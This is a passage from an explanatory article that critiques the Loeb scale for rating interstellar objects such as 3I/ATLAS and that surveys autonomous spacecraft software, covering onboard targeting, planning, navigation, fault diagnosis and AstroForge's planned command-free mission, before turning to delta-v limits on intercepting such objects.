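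| Input | Weight | 1I/ʻOumuamua (2017) | 2I/Borisov (2019) | 3I/ATLAS (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration not due to gravity | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Spectrum and composition | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Shape | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Reflectivity of the surface | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Trajectory | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Artificial signals | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manoeuvres or released objects | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
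| **Score, with pairs** | | **0.64** | **0.11** | **0.66** |
| **Level** | | **4** | **0** | **4** |

An object scoring below 0.20 is at Level 0, Level 4 starts at 0.60, and Level 10 requires 0.995. Some observations override the score so that averaging doesn't dilute decisive evidence. For example, a confirmed artificial radio signal or a controlled manoeuvre puts an object at Level 6 or higher.

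The score is not a probability, so 0.66 doesn't mean a 66% chance of alien technology. The examples don't validate the formula, because Trivedi and Loeb chose the numbers to reproduce levels that Eldadi and colleagues had already assigned.

### A network that ends in an interceptor

In January 2026, Trivedi and Loeb's *A Comprehensive Network for the Discovery and Characterization of Interstellar Objects* proposed using the score to manage every step from discovery to a visit. Only one of the three layers of the proposed Comprehensive InterStellar Objects Network (CISON), the Rubin Observatory, exists.

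The first layer would add a twin of Rubin in the northern hemisphere. An interstellar object is typically bright enough to see for weeks or months, so gaps in coverage greatly reduce the warning time. Two observatories would cover both halves of the sky and could find objects weeks earlier.

The second layer would be an optical interferometer on the Moon, where there is no air to blur images. It would combine light from separate telescopes to match the resolution of a single telescope as wide as the distance between them. To see features 1 km across in visible light on an object as far away as the Sun, the telescopes would need to be about 100 metres apart. Alerts would trigger observations automatically. An image would show whether a faint dot is a small, bright object or a large, dark one. Trivedi and Loeb estimate that it would reduce the uncertainty in the object's size from a factor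 of three to five down to 10–20%.

They measure the benefit as information gain, which is the reduction in entropy, a measure of how widely the remaining possibilities are spread. A mission planner could use the same quantity for V. People would still have to decide which unknowns count, because a more precise rotation period can yield as much information as the discovery of organic molecules.

The third layer consists of interceptor spacecraft, reserved for a few objects of high scientific return or potential risk. To decide which objects qualify, the network would track each one's score as it approached. Trivedi and Loeb (2025), in *Evolving the Loeb Scale*, had already described an automated "Loeb monitor" that recalculates the score after every observation and forecasts its value near the Earth. To stop one bad measurement from changing an object's level, the monitor uses a smoothed score:

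dS_eff/dr = (S_inst − S_eff) / L

S_inst is the latest score, S_eff the smoothed one, r the distance from the Sun, and L sets how quickly the smoothed score responds. If L equals the Earth–Sun distance and the latest score jumps from 0.40 to 0.70, the smoothed score should reach only about 0.52 by the time the object has moved half that distance. More smoothing reduces false alarms but delays the interceptor's departure.

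Trivedi and Loeb illustrate the network with an imaginary hundredth interstellar object, 100I/X, approaching at about 30 km/s. With present telescopes, its score would depend mostly on its trajectory and a guess at its shape, and its level might rise and fall until the object was close to the Sun. With CISON, the score would settle weeks earlier, and the network could declare the object harmless or escalate to an interceptor. They relied on rough estimates and did not simulate the network.

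The proposal sets no score at which an interceptor should leave and no rule for holding one back for a better object. The score is at best a rough substitute for p × V in the comparison above, and the proposal does not specify C or W.

Some formulas would also need correcting before software could use them. Trivedi and Loeb give this condition for an intercept:

Δv ≳ v_rel × (1 − t_launch / t_encounter)

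Here v_rel is the relative speed of the craft and the object, t_launch the time needed to launch and t_encounter the time left before the encounter. As written, the formula gives a lower delta-v for a slower launch, when in reality the probe would need more. A craft that has to shift its path by 10 million km needs roughly 1.2 km/s if it has 100 days, and 2.3 km/s if launch preparations use up half of them. The smoothing equation has a sign error for incoming objects. Because r shrinks as they approach, the smoothed score moves away from the latest one. An engineer would probably notice these mistakes, but an automated monitor would apply the equations as written.

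### The dispute over 3I/ATLAS

Eldadi and colleagues rated 3I/ATLAS Level 4 because of several features. Its path lay within five degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit, which has a 0.2% chance of happening at random. It passed fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. It seemed to be about 20 km across, far larger than expected for such a rare kind of object, and it showed dust but no gas. Hibberd, Crowl and Loeb had calculated many of these coincidences in *Is the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Technology?* (2025), but they called that paper "largely a pedagogical exercise" and considered a natural object by far the most likely explanation.

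Later observations weakened several of the inputs. *The illogical logic of Avi Loeb and the 3I/ATLAS clown show* (Freethought Blogs, 2025) quotes John Noonan of Auburn University, who puts the comet's diameter at one or two kilometres. According to *Assessing interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS with the 10.4 m Gran Telescopio Canarias* (2025), the missing gas was not unusual, because comets normally show none when they are more than four times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Trivedi and Loeb report that the comet was giving off cyanogen gas by the time it was about three times the Earth's distance from the Sun, yet their worked example describes it as having "dust but no gas".

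Acceleration has the largest weight. Its value of 0.70 implies about six times the reference acceleration for a comet, but Trivedi and Loeb cite no measurement for it. Marshall Eubanks and colleagues later measured the acceleration with the help of two interplanetary spacecraft and found it typical of comets, as BGR's *New Studies Can Explain Why Comet 3I/Atlas Isn't An Alien (Probably)* reported. A typical comet scores 0.5 on this input, although 0 is supposed to mean natural.

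Josh Winn, an astrophysicist at Princeton, objected to using coincidences as evidence. IBTimes UK's *What If 3I/ATLAS Is AI/ATLAS?* reports his argument that nobody had predicted any of the anomalies, and that the relevant question is how often some feature of a trajectory would look remarkable afterwards. For example, if there were 200 independent features that someone might have noticed, each with a 0.2% chance of occurring, a third of all objects would have at least one. Loeb and his co-authors also devised the scale after 3I/ATLAS was discovered, and they made alignment with the planets' orbits one of the criteria for Level 4.

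In The Debrief's *Unusual New 3I/ATLAS Discovery Suggests the Interstellar Comet Is Anomalously Massive*, Loeb argues that the anomalies together make it extremely unlikely that the object is an ordinary comet. Multiplying their probabilities is valid only if the anomalies are independent, and some of them are related. An object that travels close to the plane of the planets' orbits is more likely to pass near planets, and an overestimated size can make several other properties look strange.

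The table shows how much these disagreements affect the score. The published total leaves out two of the eight pairs. The first correction adds them, and each of the next three rows shows that corrected total with one further change. One of these changes concerns a step skipped in Trivedi and Loeb's example. For spectrum and reflectivity, their formula converts a rarity s to s/(s + 1), so rarities of 0.8 and 0.6 should become 0.44 and 0.38, but the example uses the unconverted values.

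| Calculation for 3I/ATLAS | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.66 | 4 |
| With the two missing pairs | 0.68 | 4 |
| With rarities converted | 0.57 | 3 |
| With an acceleration typical of comets | just under 0.60 | 3 |
| Without the trajectory | 0.49 | 2 |
| With all of these changes | 0.32 | 1 |

The conversion also moves ʻOumuamua to Level 3, with a score of 0.53. According to The Space Store's *Why the Controversy Around 3I/ATLAS Theories Are Good for Astronomy*, Penn State astronomer Jason Wright called the scale "linear and squishy", in contrast to the quantitative, logarithmic Torino scale. The formula makes the scale more explicit, but 3I/ATLAS can still be rated anywhere from Level 1 to Level 4, depending on choices that reasonable people could make differently.

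Wright has also offered natural explanations for individual anomalies. According to IBTimes UK's *The 3I/ATLAS Mystery*, he attributes the acceleration to gas jets and sees nothing strange about an interstellar object having a backward orbit. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (2025) reports a radio search that found no credible artificial signal. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) concludes that there is no credible evidence that any of the three objects is artificial.

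Jalopnik's *Controversial Scientist Avi Loeb Is Lashing Out At NASA And Other Researchers* reports that Loeb answered his critics by praising the humility to learn from anomalies over "the arrogance of expertise". Felton's *Avi Loeb Says Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Is "Most Likely Natural"* reports that, after the comet passed the Earth in December 2025, Loeb agreed it was "most likely natural" and said he would lower its rank unless a clear technological signature appeared. In January 2026 he still ranked it at 4 and listed 18 anomalies. Felton notes that Loeb counted the lack of a tail as an anomaly in August 2025, and later counted a tail pointing towards the Sun as one too. If opposite observations can both raise a score, it will tend to rise the longer astronomers look.

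Loeb has since proposed a criterion that avoids Winn's objection, because he stated it before finding an object that meets it. According to Fanpage.it's *La frenata non gravitazionale di un oggetto interstellare può rivelare tecnologia aliena*, an interstellar object that slowed enough for the Sun to capture it would rank near 10, since escaping gas could not slow it that much.

In IBTimes UK's *Harvard Professor Avi Loeb Warns 3I/ATLAS Could Be a Rare 'Black Swan'*, Loeb argues that an unlikely possibility with enormous consequences deserves serious attention. This expected-value argument is sound in principle and supports cheap measures such as extra telescope time. It is much harder to apply to a probe, because the decision depends on a probability that nobody has measured. Suppose visiting a comet is worth 1 and visiting an alien craft is worth 1,000. News reports attributed to Loeb a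 40% chance that the object is a craft, which would make the visit worth about 400. A chance of one in a million would make it worth about 1.001.

False alarms also make later claims harder to believe. Felton cites the astronomer Bryan Gaensler, who fears a "boy who cried wolf" problem if researchers do find evidence of extraterrestrial life. An automated system that repeatedly recommended interceptors for ordinary comets would have the same problem when it found a good target.

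### Who sets the weights

Trivedi and Loeb chose the present weights themselves. They suggest that a working group of the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the main international body of professional astronomers, could refine them. Eldadi and colleagues want the IAU to adopt the scale formally, as it did with the Torino scale in 1999. They think machine learning could help with quick first classifications but that human judgement should decide the higher levels.

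Choosing the weights partly decides what a mission is for. A chemist might give most of the weight to unusual ices, and a planetary-defence agency to the risk of impact. On the Loeb scale, an ordinary comet from another star counts as insignificant, even though a sample of its gas would be the first from another planetary system. Astronomers think 3I/ATLAS may be 12 billion years old, according to IBTimes UK's *Where is the 3I/ATLAS Now?* (2026). That age would be an excellent reason to visit it, but it would not raise the comet's score for artificiality.

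Institutional influence also affects whose priorities count. In July 2026, CBS News' *White House UFO council will be led by Harvard professor* reported that Loeb would lead a scientific advisory council on UFOs for the White House. The role gives him no authority over space missions, but it shows that a contested way of ranking objects can gain political support without first persuading most astronomers.

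A mission's planners could choose its weights through consultation and simulations, as Rubin's astronomers did for their survey, provided they fixed the weights before a target appeared. Once an attractive object has been found, its supporters have a reason to prefer weights that favour it.

### Valuing something new

Software that learns from earlier choices, as the Blanco telescope's network did, will tend to favour objects that resemble earlier targets. It could learn to recognise a supernova worth observing from thousands of examples, but only three interstellar objects are known, and no spacecraft was built to visit any of them.

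Novelty detection takes the opposite approach and looks for objects that differ from the known ones. The rarity measure in the Loeb scale is a simple example:

s = 1 − 2 × min(F, 1 − F)

An object's rarity on a given property is |2F − 1|, where F is the fraction of known objects with a lower value. An object in the middle of the range has a rarity of 0, and one at the 95th percentile has 0.9. An ordinary object scores 0.5 on average, so it will nearly always look rare on at least one property if the list is long. A faulty measurement can also produce the same high score as a new kind of comet.

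The problem is worse when few objects are known. If three objects are known and a fourth comes from the same population, there is a 50% chance that it will set a new high or low for any given property. With 100 known objects, the chance is about 2%. In Scientific American's *Search for Alien Technology on Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS Comes Up Empty*, Sofia Sheikh of the SETI Institute says astronomers need to understand the natural range of interstellar objects before they can identify a real anomaly. Trivedi and Loeb therefore expect scores to change in hindsight, with some objects that seemed strange turning out to be typical and others looking stranger than before. A probe may already have left by the time astronomers revise its target's score.

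Even a reliable novelty detector could not determine whether an unfamiliar object was worth visiting. Ranking objects by information gain would partly solve this problem, since visiting a poorly understood object should remove more uncertainty than visiting a familiar one. But information gain can be calculated only for unknowns that the model already includes, such as size or composition, and the most valuable discovery might be a property that nobody thought to include.

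Developers could test a system's judgement by leaving a class of objects out of its training data. They might train it only on what astronomers knew before 2017, show it the first observations of ʻOumuamua among thousands of ordinary comets, asteroids and faulty images, and see whether it judged ʻOumuamua worth a probe. A fair test would need many such cases, because a system that sends a probe to everything unusual would also pass this one.

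## Flying a mission without commands from Earth

A spacecraft far from Earth may have to act before anyone on the ground knows a decision is needed. To fly without commands, it has to choose what to observe, plan its activities, navigate and diagnose its own faults. Spacecraft have demonstrated all four abilities, but mostly one at a time, for short periods and with people ready to step in. Mistakes also differ in severity, since a wrong diagnosis can end a mission, while a rover that picks an uninteresting rock loses one observation.

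### Choosing targets on board

In 2003, NASA began testing software called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the ground in many wavelengths. The software searched new images for things scientists had described in advance, such as floodwater, breaking ice or the infrared glow of lava. When it found one, it sent a planning program a request for another observation on a later orbit. In May 2004, the satellite detected heat from the lava lake of Mount Erebus in Antarctica and scheduled a second observation by itself. NASA kept using the system until the mission ended in 2017.

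The Mars rovers Opportunity, Curiosity and Perseverance have used a program called AEGIS to choose targets for their instruments. On Curiosity it aims ChemCam, a laser that vaporises a tiny spot of rock so that a spectrometer can determine its composition. A drive usually ends somewhere scientists have not yet seen, and without AEGIS they would have to wait for pictures before choosing a rock.

AEGIS searches an image from the navigation camera for edges, where the brightness changes sharply. It joins the edges into closed outlines and treats each outline as a possible rock. Then it measures the size, brightness and shape of each one and discards unsuitable candidates. It ranks the rest by how well they match a profile that scientists sent beforehand, such as "large and pale", and the laser fires at the highest-ranked target.

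Raymond Francis of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* in 2017 that, over 2.5 km of driving through new terrain, AEGIS selected the material scientists most wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. This is good evidence that AEGIS finds what scientists request. It is little help in judging whether the program would find something valuable that they had not thought to request, which is the harder problem for a probe visiting a new kind of object.

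Rules written by experts can also work on measurements other than pictures. The MEDOS system combines several kinds of data to recognise events that scientists have defined, and assigns lower confidence when a sensor is poorly calibrated. NASA has verified it in flight on the Magnetospheric Multiscale mission, which studies Earth's magnetic field.

CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite, can look ahead and choose what to photograph. In a 2025 test of a method called Dynamic Targeting, it tilted forward 40 to 50 degrees, took an image and used a neural network to detect clouds. Planning software then picked a clear patch of ground, and the satellite tilted back to photograph it. According to NASA JPL, the whole process took 60 to 90 seconds without human involvement. The time is limited because, from an altitude of 500 km, a camera tilted this far sees ground about 430 to 630 km ahead, and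 the satellite passes over it 60 to 90 seconds later.

A detector built for clouds or lava can't search for anything else. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, can in principle search for anything that someone can describe, so operators could change the target by sending a sentence instead of new software. In April 2026, JPL software using such a model aboard YAM-9, a satellite run by the company Loft Orbital, found its target. The vision-language model was new, but Earth Observing-1 had found a target without analysts on the ground 22 years earlier, using its lava detector. Fernholz (2026), in *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*, therefore errs in calling the YAM-9 search the first time an Earth-observation satellite had done this. One successful search can't establish how often the model would overlook a target or find one that isn't there.

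### Planning activities

A spacecraft cannot observe a target if it lacks the power or has to point its antenna at Earth at that moment. Planning software starts with a list of goals and a model of the spacecraft, which specifies how long each activity takes, what resources it uses and which activities cannot happen at the same time. It then searches for a schedule that meets the goals within these limits.

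Suppose a probe needs ten minutes to photograph an asteroid and an hour to send data to Earth, and must turn in between. Its planning software has to leave time for the turn and check that the battery will last. If the photography overruns, the software can shorten or move the transmission, or drop the lowest-priority activity. The planning software on Earth Observing-1 revised its schedule this way as conditions changed.

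NASA first gave such a planner control of a spacecraft in May 1999, on the technology probe Deep Space 1. In the software, called Remote Agent, a planner turned general goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program checked that the hardware was working as expected. Controllers could therefore send goals instead of a detailed sequence of commands.

The first run began on 17 May. The next day, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine as planned, because two parts of the software were each waiting for the other. Engineers stopped the experiment, found the cause and started a shorter run on 21 May, which completed the remaining tests.

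Language models have more recently helped with planning done on Earth. On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's model Claude. Claude analysed images and slope data from orbit, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and set waypoints. It wrote the commands in the rover's markup language, and critiqued and revised its route.

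Before the commands went to Mars, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to NASA JPL. They also reviewed the route and made only minor changes, according to Anthropic's account, *Four Hundred Meters on Mars*. Ground-level images that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, so the engineers split that stretch of the route into smaller segments.

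The drives are evidence that a language model can do much of a route planner's work, but the model ran on Earth and people approved and sent everything, so they don't show that a mission can fly without commands. The correction also shows a weakness that review can hide. Claude's plan was reasonable given the images it had, but somebody else had to notice that better ones existed.

### Navigating

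Controllers usually locate a probe by timing radio signals and measuring how its motion shifts their frequency. A craft can also find its own position by photographing asteroids or planets against the background stars. If it knows where an asteroid should be, the direction in which the asteroid appears places the craft somewhere along a line. A second asteroid, in another direction, narrows this to a point.

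The error grows with distance. A direction error of one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) puts the position off by about 485 km if the asteroid is 100 million km away, but by only 5 km at 1 million km. Navigation software therefore combines each measurement with a prediction from the craft's earlier motion:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²)

Here σ_p is the uncertainty of the prediction and σ_m is the uncertainty of the measurement. If these are 1,000 km and 500 km, K is 0.8, so the software moves its estimate four-fifths of the way towards the measurement. The combined uncertainty is about 450 km, which is smaller than either alone.

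NASA is developing AstroNav, a system that combines images with radio signals from Earth, timed by an onboard atomic clock. A spacecraft using it could calculate its own trajectory, but a station on Earth would still have to transmit the radio signals.

A separate navigation program on Deep Space 1 guided the craft to within about 26 km of the asteroid Braille in July 1999. The asteroid looked fainter than expected and the program lost track of it, so the craft got no close-up pictures.

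DART's final approach in September 2022 went much better. The craft had to hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across, at 6.1 km/s, some 11 million km from Earth. Signals took 37 seconds each way, so DART would have travelled about 450 km in the time needed to send a picture to Earth and receive a command. About four hours before impact, a program called SMART Nav took over the steering. It first tracked Didymos, the larger asteroid that Dimorphos orbits, then switched to Dimorphos in the last hour, once the camera could tell the two apart.

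Steering towards a collision depends on a simple principle. If the direction of the target stays constant as the craft approaches, the craft will hit it. If the direction changes, the craft will miss by

miss distance = v × t² × ω

where v is the closing speed, t the time left and ω the rate at which the direction changes, in radians per second. Ten minutes before DART's impact, a change of a tenth of an arcsecond per second would have meant a miss of about 1.1 km. Early corrections are also cheaper. Shifting the impact point by 1 km takes 1.7 m/s with ten minutes left, but 6.7 m/s with two and a half minutes left, which is when DART stopped manoeuvring. It hit about 25 metres from the centre of Dimorphos.

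The hardware for this kind of flying is becoming simpler. In the Remora mission, an Impulse Space spacecraft made an autonomous rendezvous in low Earth orbit using a single lightweight camera and Starfish Space's software, according to *Starfish Space announce Autonomous Rendezvous and Proximity mission success with Impulse Space* (Bergin, 2025). Near the Moon, the small satellite CAPSTONE has run a machine-learning program that calculates and checks manoeuvres without human involvement, according to its operator, Advanced Space (2024).

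Neural networks have also begun to control which way a satellite points. Researchers at the University of Würzburg trained one by reinforcement learning in simulation, then tested it on the small satellite InnoCube in October 2025. The US Air Force Research Laboratory uploaded a network to another small satellite, where it turned the craft to its objective within a single orbit (AFRL, 2026). Conventional controllers already do this well. A network might adapt better to a damaged craft, but a short flight on a healthy satellite doesn't test that.

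Engineers can limit the harm a learned program might do by using it only to suggest a starting point. A Stanford team did this when planning paths for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station. A neural network trained on earlier solutions provides a first guess, known as a warm start, and an optimiser then searches for a path that meets the safety limits. A bad guess may slow the search, but the optimiser still applies the limits. According to Stanford University (2025), the team tested 18 trajectories, using virtual obstacles to avoid real collisions. Operators could abort any run, and a second robot stood by.

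### Diagnosing faults

Most spacecraft respond to faults with automated rules. If a voltage or temperature goes outside its permitted range, the software may switch to a backup component. If that doesn't help, the software puts the craft into safe mode. The craft then turns off everything inessential, points its solar panels at the Sun and waits for instructions.

Safe mode can handle faults that nobody foresaw because the software only has to keep the craft safe until people work out what went wrong. New Horizons went into safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby, when its main computer became overloaded. Engineers traced the problem to a timing flaw in the commands and had the craft ready to resume its observations by 7 July, although each message and its reply took nine hours. A craft that takes no commands can still enter safe mode, but it has to recover without help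 from Earth.

To do so, it needs to work out the cause. Remote Agent's diagnosis program had a model of the spacecraft's components, the ways each could fail and the measurements that each failure would produce. When the measurements did not match normal operation, it searched for the most likely explanation. In simplified form, the probability of a diagnosis d is

P(d | measurements) = P(d) / sum of P over all diagnoses that fit the measurements

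Suppose a thruster appears not to fire. Its electronics may have locked up (1 time in 200), its valve may have stuck (1 in 1,000), or it may have fired while two sensors gave wrong readings (1 in 10,000). Given these rates, there is an 82% chance that the electronics are the cause, 16% that the valve is, and 2% that the sensors are. The program would reset the electronics first. If the reset didn't help and the program could rule out the electronics, the probability of a stuck valve would rise to 91%, and the craft could switch to other thrusters.

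Engineers gave Remote Agent three simulated faults in flight. It reactivated a failed electronics unit, recognised that a sensor was giving false information, and switched to a mode that did not need a stuck thruster. These results were impressive for 1999, but the engineers had built all three kinds of fault into the model.

The calculation gives a confident answer even when the true cause is missing from the list. If a small meteoroid had cut the thruster's fuel line, the three probabilities above would still add up to 100%. Designers can add an "unknown" diagnosis that fits any measurement, so that the software can detect when its other explanations have failed, but this diagnosis doesn't indicate what to do next.

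Machine learning can detect faults without a list of them. A program learns what normal measurements look like and flags departures from them. Like a search for rare objects, this method produces false alarms. If a craft reads 2,500 sensors every second and each reading has a one-in-a-million chance of looking abnormal by accident, there will be about 216 false alarms a day. Requiring several abnormal readings in a row would remove most of these, but not the alarms caused by a drifting sensor or by an environment missing from the program's training data.

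After detecting an anomaly, a craft must also diagnose and respond to it. CAPSTONE has carried a machine-learning model designed to classify navigation anomalies. Boeing (2026) has built a prototype that detects unusual behaviour, runs checks and suggests fixes. It expects future systems to take "safe, preset steps" without waiting for the ground. Such steps could save a craft that has lost contact, but engineers have to think of them in advance.

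### AstroForge's mission without commands

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to fly its probes without operators on the ground. This is partly to save money, because a large fleet would need many operators. Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA* reports that about a hundred operators worked in eight-hour shifts on OSIRIS-REx, the NASA mission that reached the asteroid Bennu in 2018.

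The company has not yet operated a spacecraft successfully in deep space. It built its first asteroid probe, Odin, in less than ten months for about $3.5 million and gave it a 30% chance of success, according to Snowden's *Odin't*. Odin launched on 26 February 2025 and was supposed to fly past a near-Earth asteroid. The main ground station, in Australia, had technical problems during the first hours. An amateur radio operator in Germany picked up a faint signal about seven hours after launch, and the team detected another at 15 hours but never established lasting contact.

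Several things went wrong at once, and software on board could have helped with only some of them:

| Problem | What could have helped |
|---|---|
| One ground station used the wrong polarisation and another the wrong pointing coordinates | Checking the stations before launch |
| The radio's power amplifier was not on by default | A fixed rule to switch it on at start-up |
| The solar panels probably failed to deploy properly | More testing, or repeated attempts to deploy them while power lasted |
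| The battery lasted about 2.5 hours without the panels | More battery capacity |

AstroForge at first considered the solar panels the most likely cause of Odin's failure. It later concluded that they had not deployed properly and had left the spacecraft short of power, according to ISS Tracker's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*. Tests before launch had revealed a possible problem with the panels. AstroForge also decided that future craft should send a radio beacon automatically as soon as they start up. This ordinary automation might have helped Odin more than a sophisticated diagnosis program.

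In *Flight Software at AstroForge*, published in October 2025, AstroForge's chief executive, Gialich, wrote that good flight software keeps a craft within its thermal and power limits, copes with hardware failures and gives operators clear information. In a post on 22 September 2026, he announced Solo, a program that would replace those operators. Solo runs on top of the existing flight software, which follows fixed rules based on physics. According to Clubic, Solo monitors about 2,500 sensors. The company, quoted in N+'s *Compañía de Minería Espacial Lanzará su Primera Misión Autónoma en 2027*, says Solo detects abnormal behaviour, determines a response and coordinates the systems that carry it out. These tasks cover diagnosis and part of planning, but the company's description doesn't include how often Solo's diagnoses are right.

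Solo will first fly on DeepSpace-2, a 200-kilogram craft that is meant to reach a near-Earth asteroid and may try to land on it. Engineers will stay in control while Solo runs in shadow mode, processing live data and making decisions that the craft does not carry out.

The next mission, Autonomy-1, will fly in Earth orbit (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). Gialich wrote that after the craft separates from its rocket, "we do not intend to send the spacecraft a single command." The craft will carry COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun's influence on space, and send measurements and records of Solo's decisions to the ground.

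That wording leaves open whether Autonomy-1 will carry a command receiver. N+ reports that the craft will be unable to receive instructions, but AstroForge's quoted statements describe only what the company intends to send. With a working receiver, engineers could stop the experiment and rescue the craft, and AstroForge would be choosing not to command it. Without one, nobody could intervene, which raises the question of how a government could supervise the craft.

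The order of the two flights has become less certain since the announcement. AstroForge expected DeepSpace-2 to launch in late 2026 with Intuitive Machines' lunar lander IM-3. *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026) reported in October that IM-3 had slipped into 2027, and NASA's *Moon Base* launch listing now gives early 2027. Autonomy-1 will go up on the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova Pathfinder rocket, which *New Space Coast rocket coming* (Tribou) describes as on track to launch before summer 2027. If both schedules hold, AstroForge may have only a few months to learn from shadow mode before it relies on Solo, and a further delay to IM-3 could leave it no time at all.

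Gialich also wrote that Autonomy-1 would be the first mission to finish without a single command after separation. Taken literally, this is wrong. Sputnik 1, launched in 1957, had no command receiver, and ESA's Huygens probe, which landed on Saturn's moon Titan in January 2005, could not receive commands after it left its mother ship three weeks earlier. Both craft were automated rather than autonomous, so Autonomy-1 would still do something new if Solo made it autonomous.

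### Testing for unforeseen faults

These demonstrations do not yet amount to a self-directed mission, and fault diagnosis is the weakest part. Target selection has been in routine use for years, and DART's navigation succeeded in a hard test on its only attempt. Diagnosis programs have mostly handled faults that their designers anticipated, while people have solved the unexpected ones, as they did with Voyager 1's damaged memory in 2024.

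A recent case fits this pattern. In November 2026, Caltech announced that its robot ASTRA had assembled a section of an antenna frame in space. DARPA, the US defence research agency that funded the work, called it autonomous. But engineers on Earth had to diagnose a problem during the assembly and send a workaround, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Caltech’s ASTRA robot built a truss bay in orbit. What’s next?*. The robot added one section to the two already in place at launch, and the full antenna needs 11.

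People can't rescue every craft either. The same month, Starfish Space, NASA and their partner Astro Digital gave up on Otter, a satellite-servicing craft that had developed a fault in orbit (Wall, 2026, *Starfish Space loses contact with 1st 'Otter' servicing spacecraft*). Losses like this are the best argument for more onboard diagnosis, since software can act when the radio link has failed, although they don't show that software would have found the cause.

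The autonomous software can itself cause the fault. Ground tests had missed the deadlock in Remote Agent because it depended on the exact timing of two processes. Before the flight, Klaus Havelund and colleagues at NASA had examined part of the software with a model checker, a program that systematically explores possible sequences of events. They found several errors, including one of the same type as the later deadlock but in a different part of the code. A model checker can find errors that ordinary tests miss, but only in the software and conditions that engineers give it.

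Flights alone cannot supply enough tests. If a system completes n independent trials without failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Even if all 18 Astrobee trajectories had been flawless, the failure rate could have been as high as 15%. Demonstrating a rate below 1% would take 299 flawless trials. Engineers therefore rely on simulations, where they can run thousands of cases, but the number of possible cases grows quickly as more faults occur together. A craft with 100 components that can each fail in one way has 100 single faults, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Simulations also can't test kinds of failure that their developers left out.

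Combining the four abilities adds further risks. If each had an independent 99% chance of getting through a month without a fatal mistake, the craft would have only a 62% chance of surviving a year. In practice, the mistakes would not be independent. For example, a faulty sensor could cause the navigation software to calculate that the craft was drifting. The planner would then schedule a correction, and the craft would burn propellant to leave the correct course.

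Shadow mode can reveal Solo's bad decisions but not their consequences, because the craft on DeepSpace-2 will face situations produced by the engineers' commands rather than Solo's. Solo could therefore do well in shadow mode and still get into trouble once it controls a craft. The Blanco telescope's network had a similar problem, falling behind once it scheduled whole nights in simulation.

Autonomy-1 will be the first real test of that, but a flight without faults would reveal little about diagnosis. AstroForge could make the test more informative by having people outside the Solo team program simulated faults into the craft before launch, set to appear during the flight. Some of these faults should be of kinds that Solo's developers have never seen. AstroForge could also publish beforehand what would count as a correct response.

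## Sending a probe at short notice

Software can send a probe only if the probe has been built and has enough propellant to reach its target. Interstellar objects leave little time to build a probe or supply the propellant. *The visibility of the Ōtautahi-Oxford interstellar object population model in LSST* (2025) estimates that Rubin's survey will find about half of its interstellar objects before they pass closest to the Sun, and most of those only 60 to 360 days before.

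### Delta-v and warning time

If there were no gravity, a change of speed would move a craft away from its original path by

shift = Δv × time left

If a craft changes its speed by 1 km/s one year before an encounter, it will end up about 32 million km from where it would otherwise have been, or 0.21 astronomical units (au, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). With six months' warning the shift is 16 million km, and with one month's warning it is 2.6 million km.

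The formula works well far from the Sun. In late 2015, after passing Pluto, NASA's New Horizons changed its speed by about 57 m/s to head for Arrokoth, a small body discovered eight years after the probe's launch. It arrived a little over three years later, so the burns had shifted its path by roughly 5.7 million km.

Near the Earth's orbit, the Sun's gravity greatly affects how far a push moves a craft, and the effect depends on the direction of the push. A craft that speeds up by 1 km/s along the Earth's orbit moves into a larger, slower orbit. After a year it is roughly 100 million km behind where it would have been, three times the simple estimate. A push of the same size at right angles to the plane of the orbit takes the craft no more than 5 million km from the plane, because the Sun pulls it back, and it crosses the plane again after six months. The same delta-v may therefore be more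 than enough to reach one object and far too little to reach another at the same distance.

### Redirecting a craft in flight

Space agencies have redirected spacecraft before, usually with plenty of notice. Universe Today's *Could We Launch a Mission to Chase Down Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS?* mentions that after OSIRIS-REx delivered its samples of Bennu, NASA sent it on towards the asteroid Apophis, which it will meet in 2029. Astronomers had known the orbit of Apophis for years.

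There was much less warning of 3I/ATLAS. *The Feasibility of a Spacecraft Flyby with the Third Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (Yaginuma, Frincke and colleagues, 2025) calculates the delta-v a craft would have needed to fly past the comet from Earth or Mars. For each departure date, the paper tries a range of flight times, finds the orbit from the planet to the comet's future position for each, and keeps the one with the lowest delta-v. Delta-v here means the speed a craft must have left over after escaping the planet's gravity.

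| Starting point | Departure | Delta-v | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10 January 2025 | 6.9 km/s | 248 days |
| Earth | 1 July 2025 (discovery) | 24.0 km/s | 137 days |
| Earth | 15 December 2025 | 71.2 km/s | 198 days |
| Mars | 6 March 2025 | 2.0 km/s | 212 days |
| Mars | 1 July 2025 (discovery) | 3.5 km/s | 94 days |
| Mars | 10 August 2025 | 6.2 km/s | 54 days |

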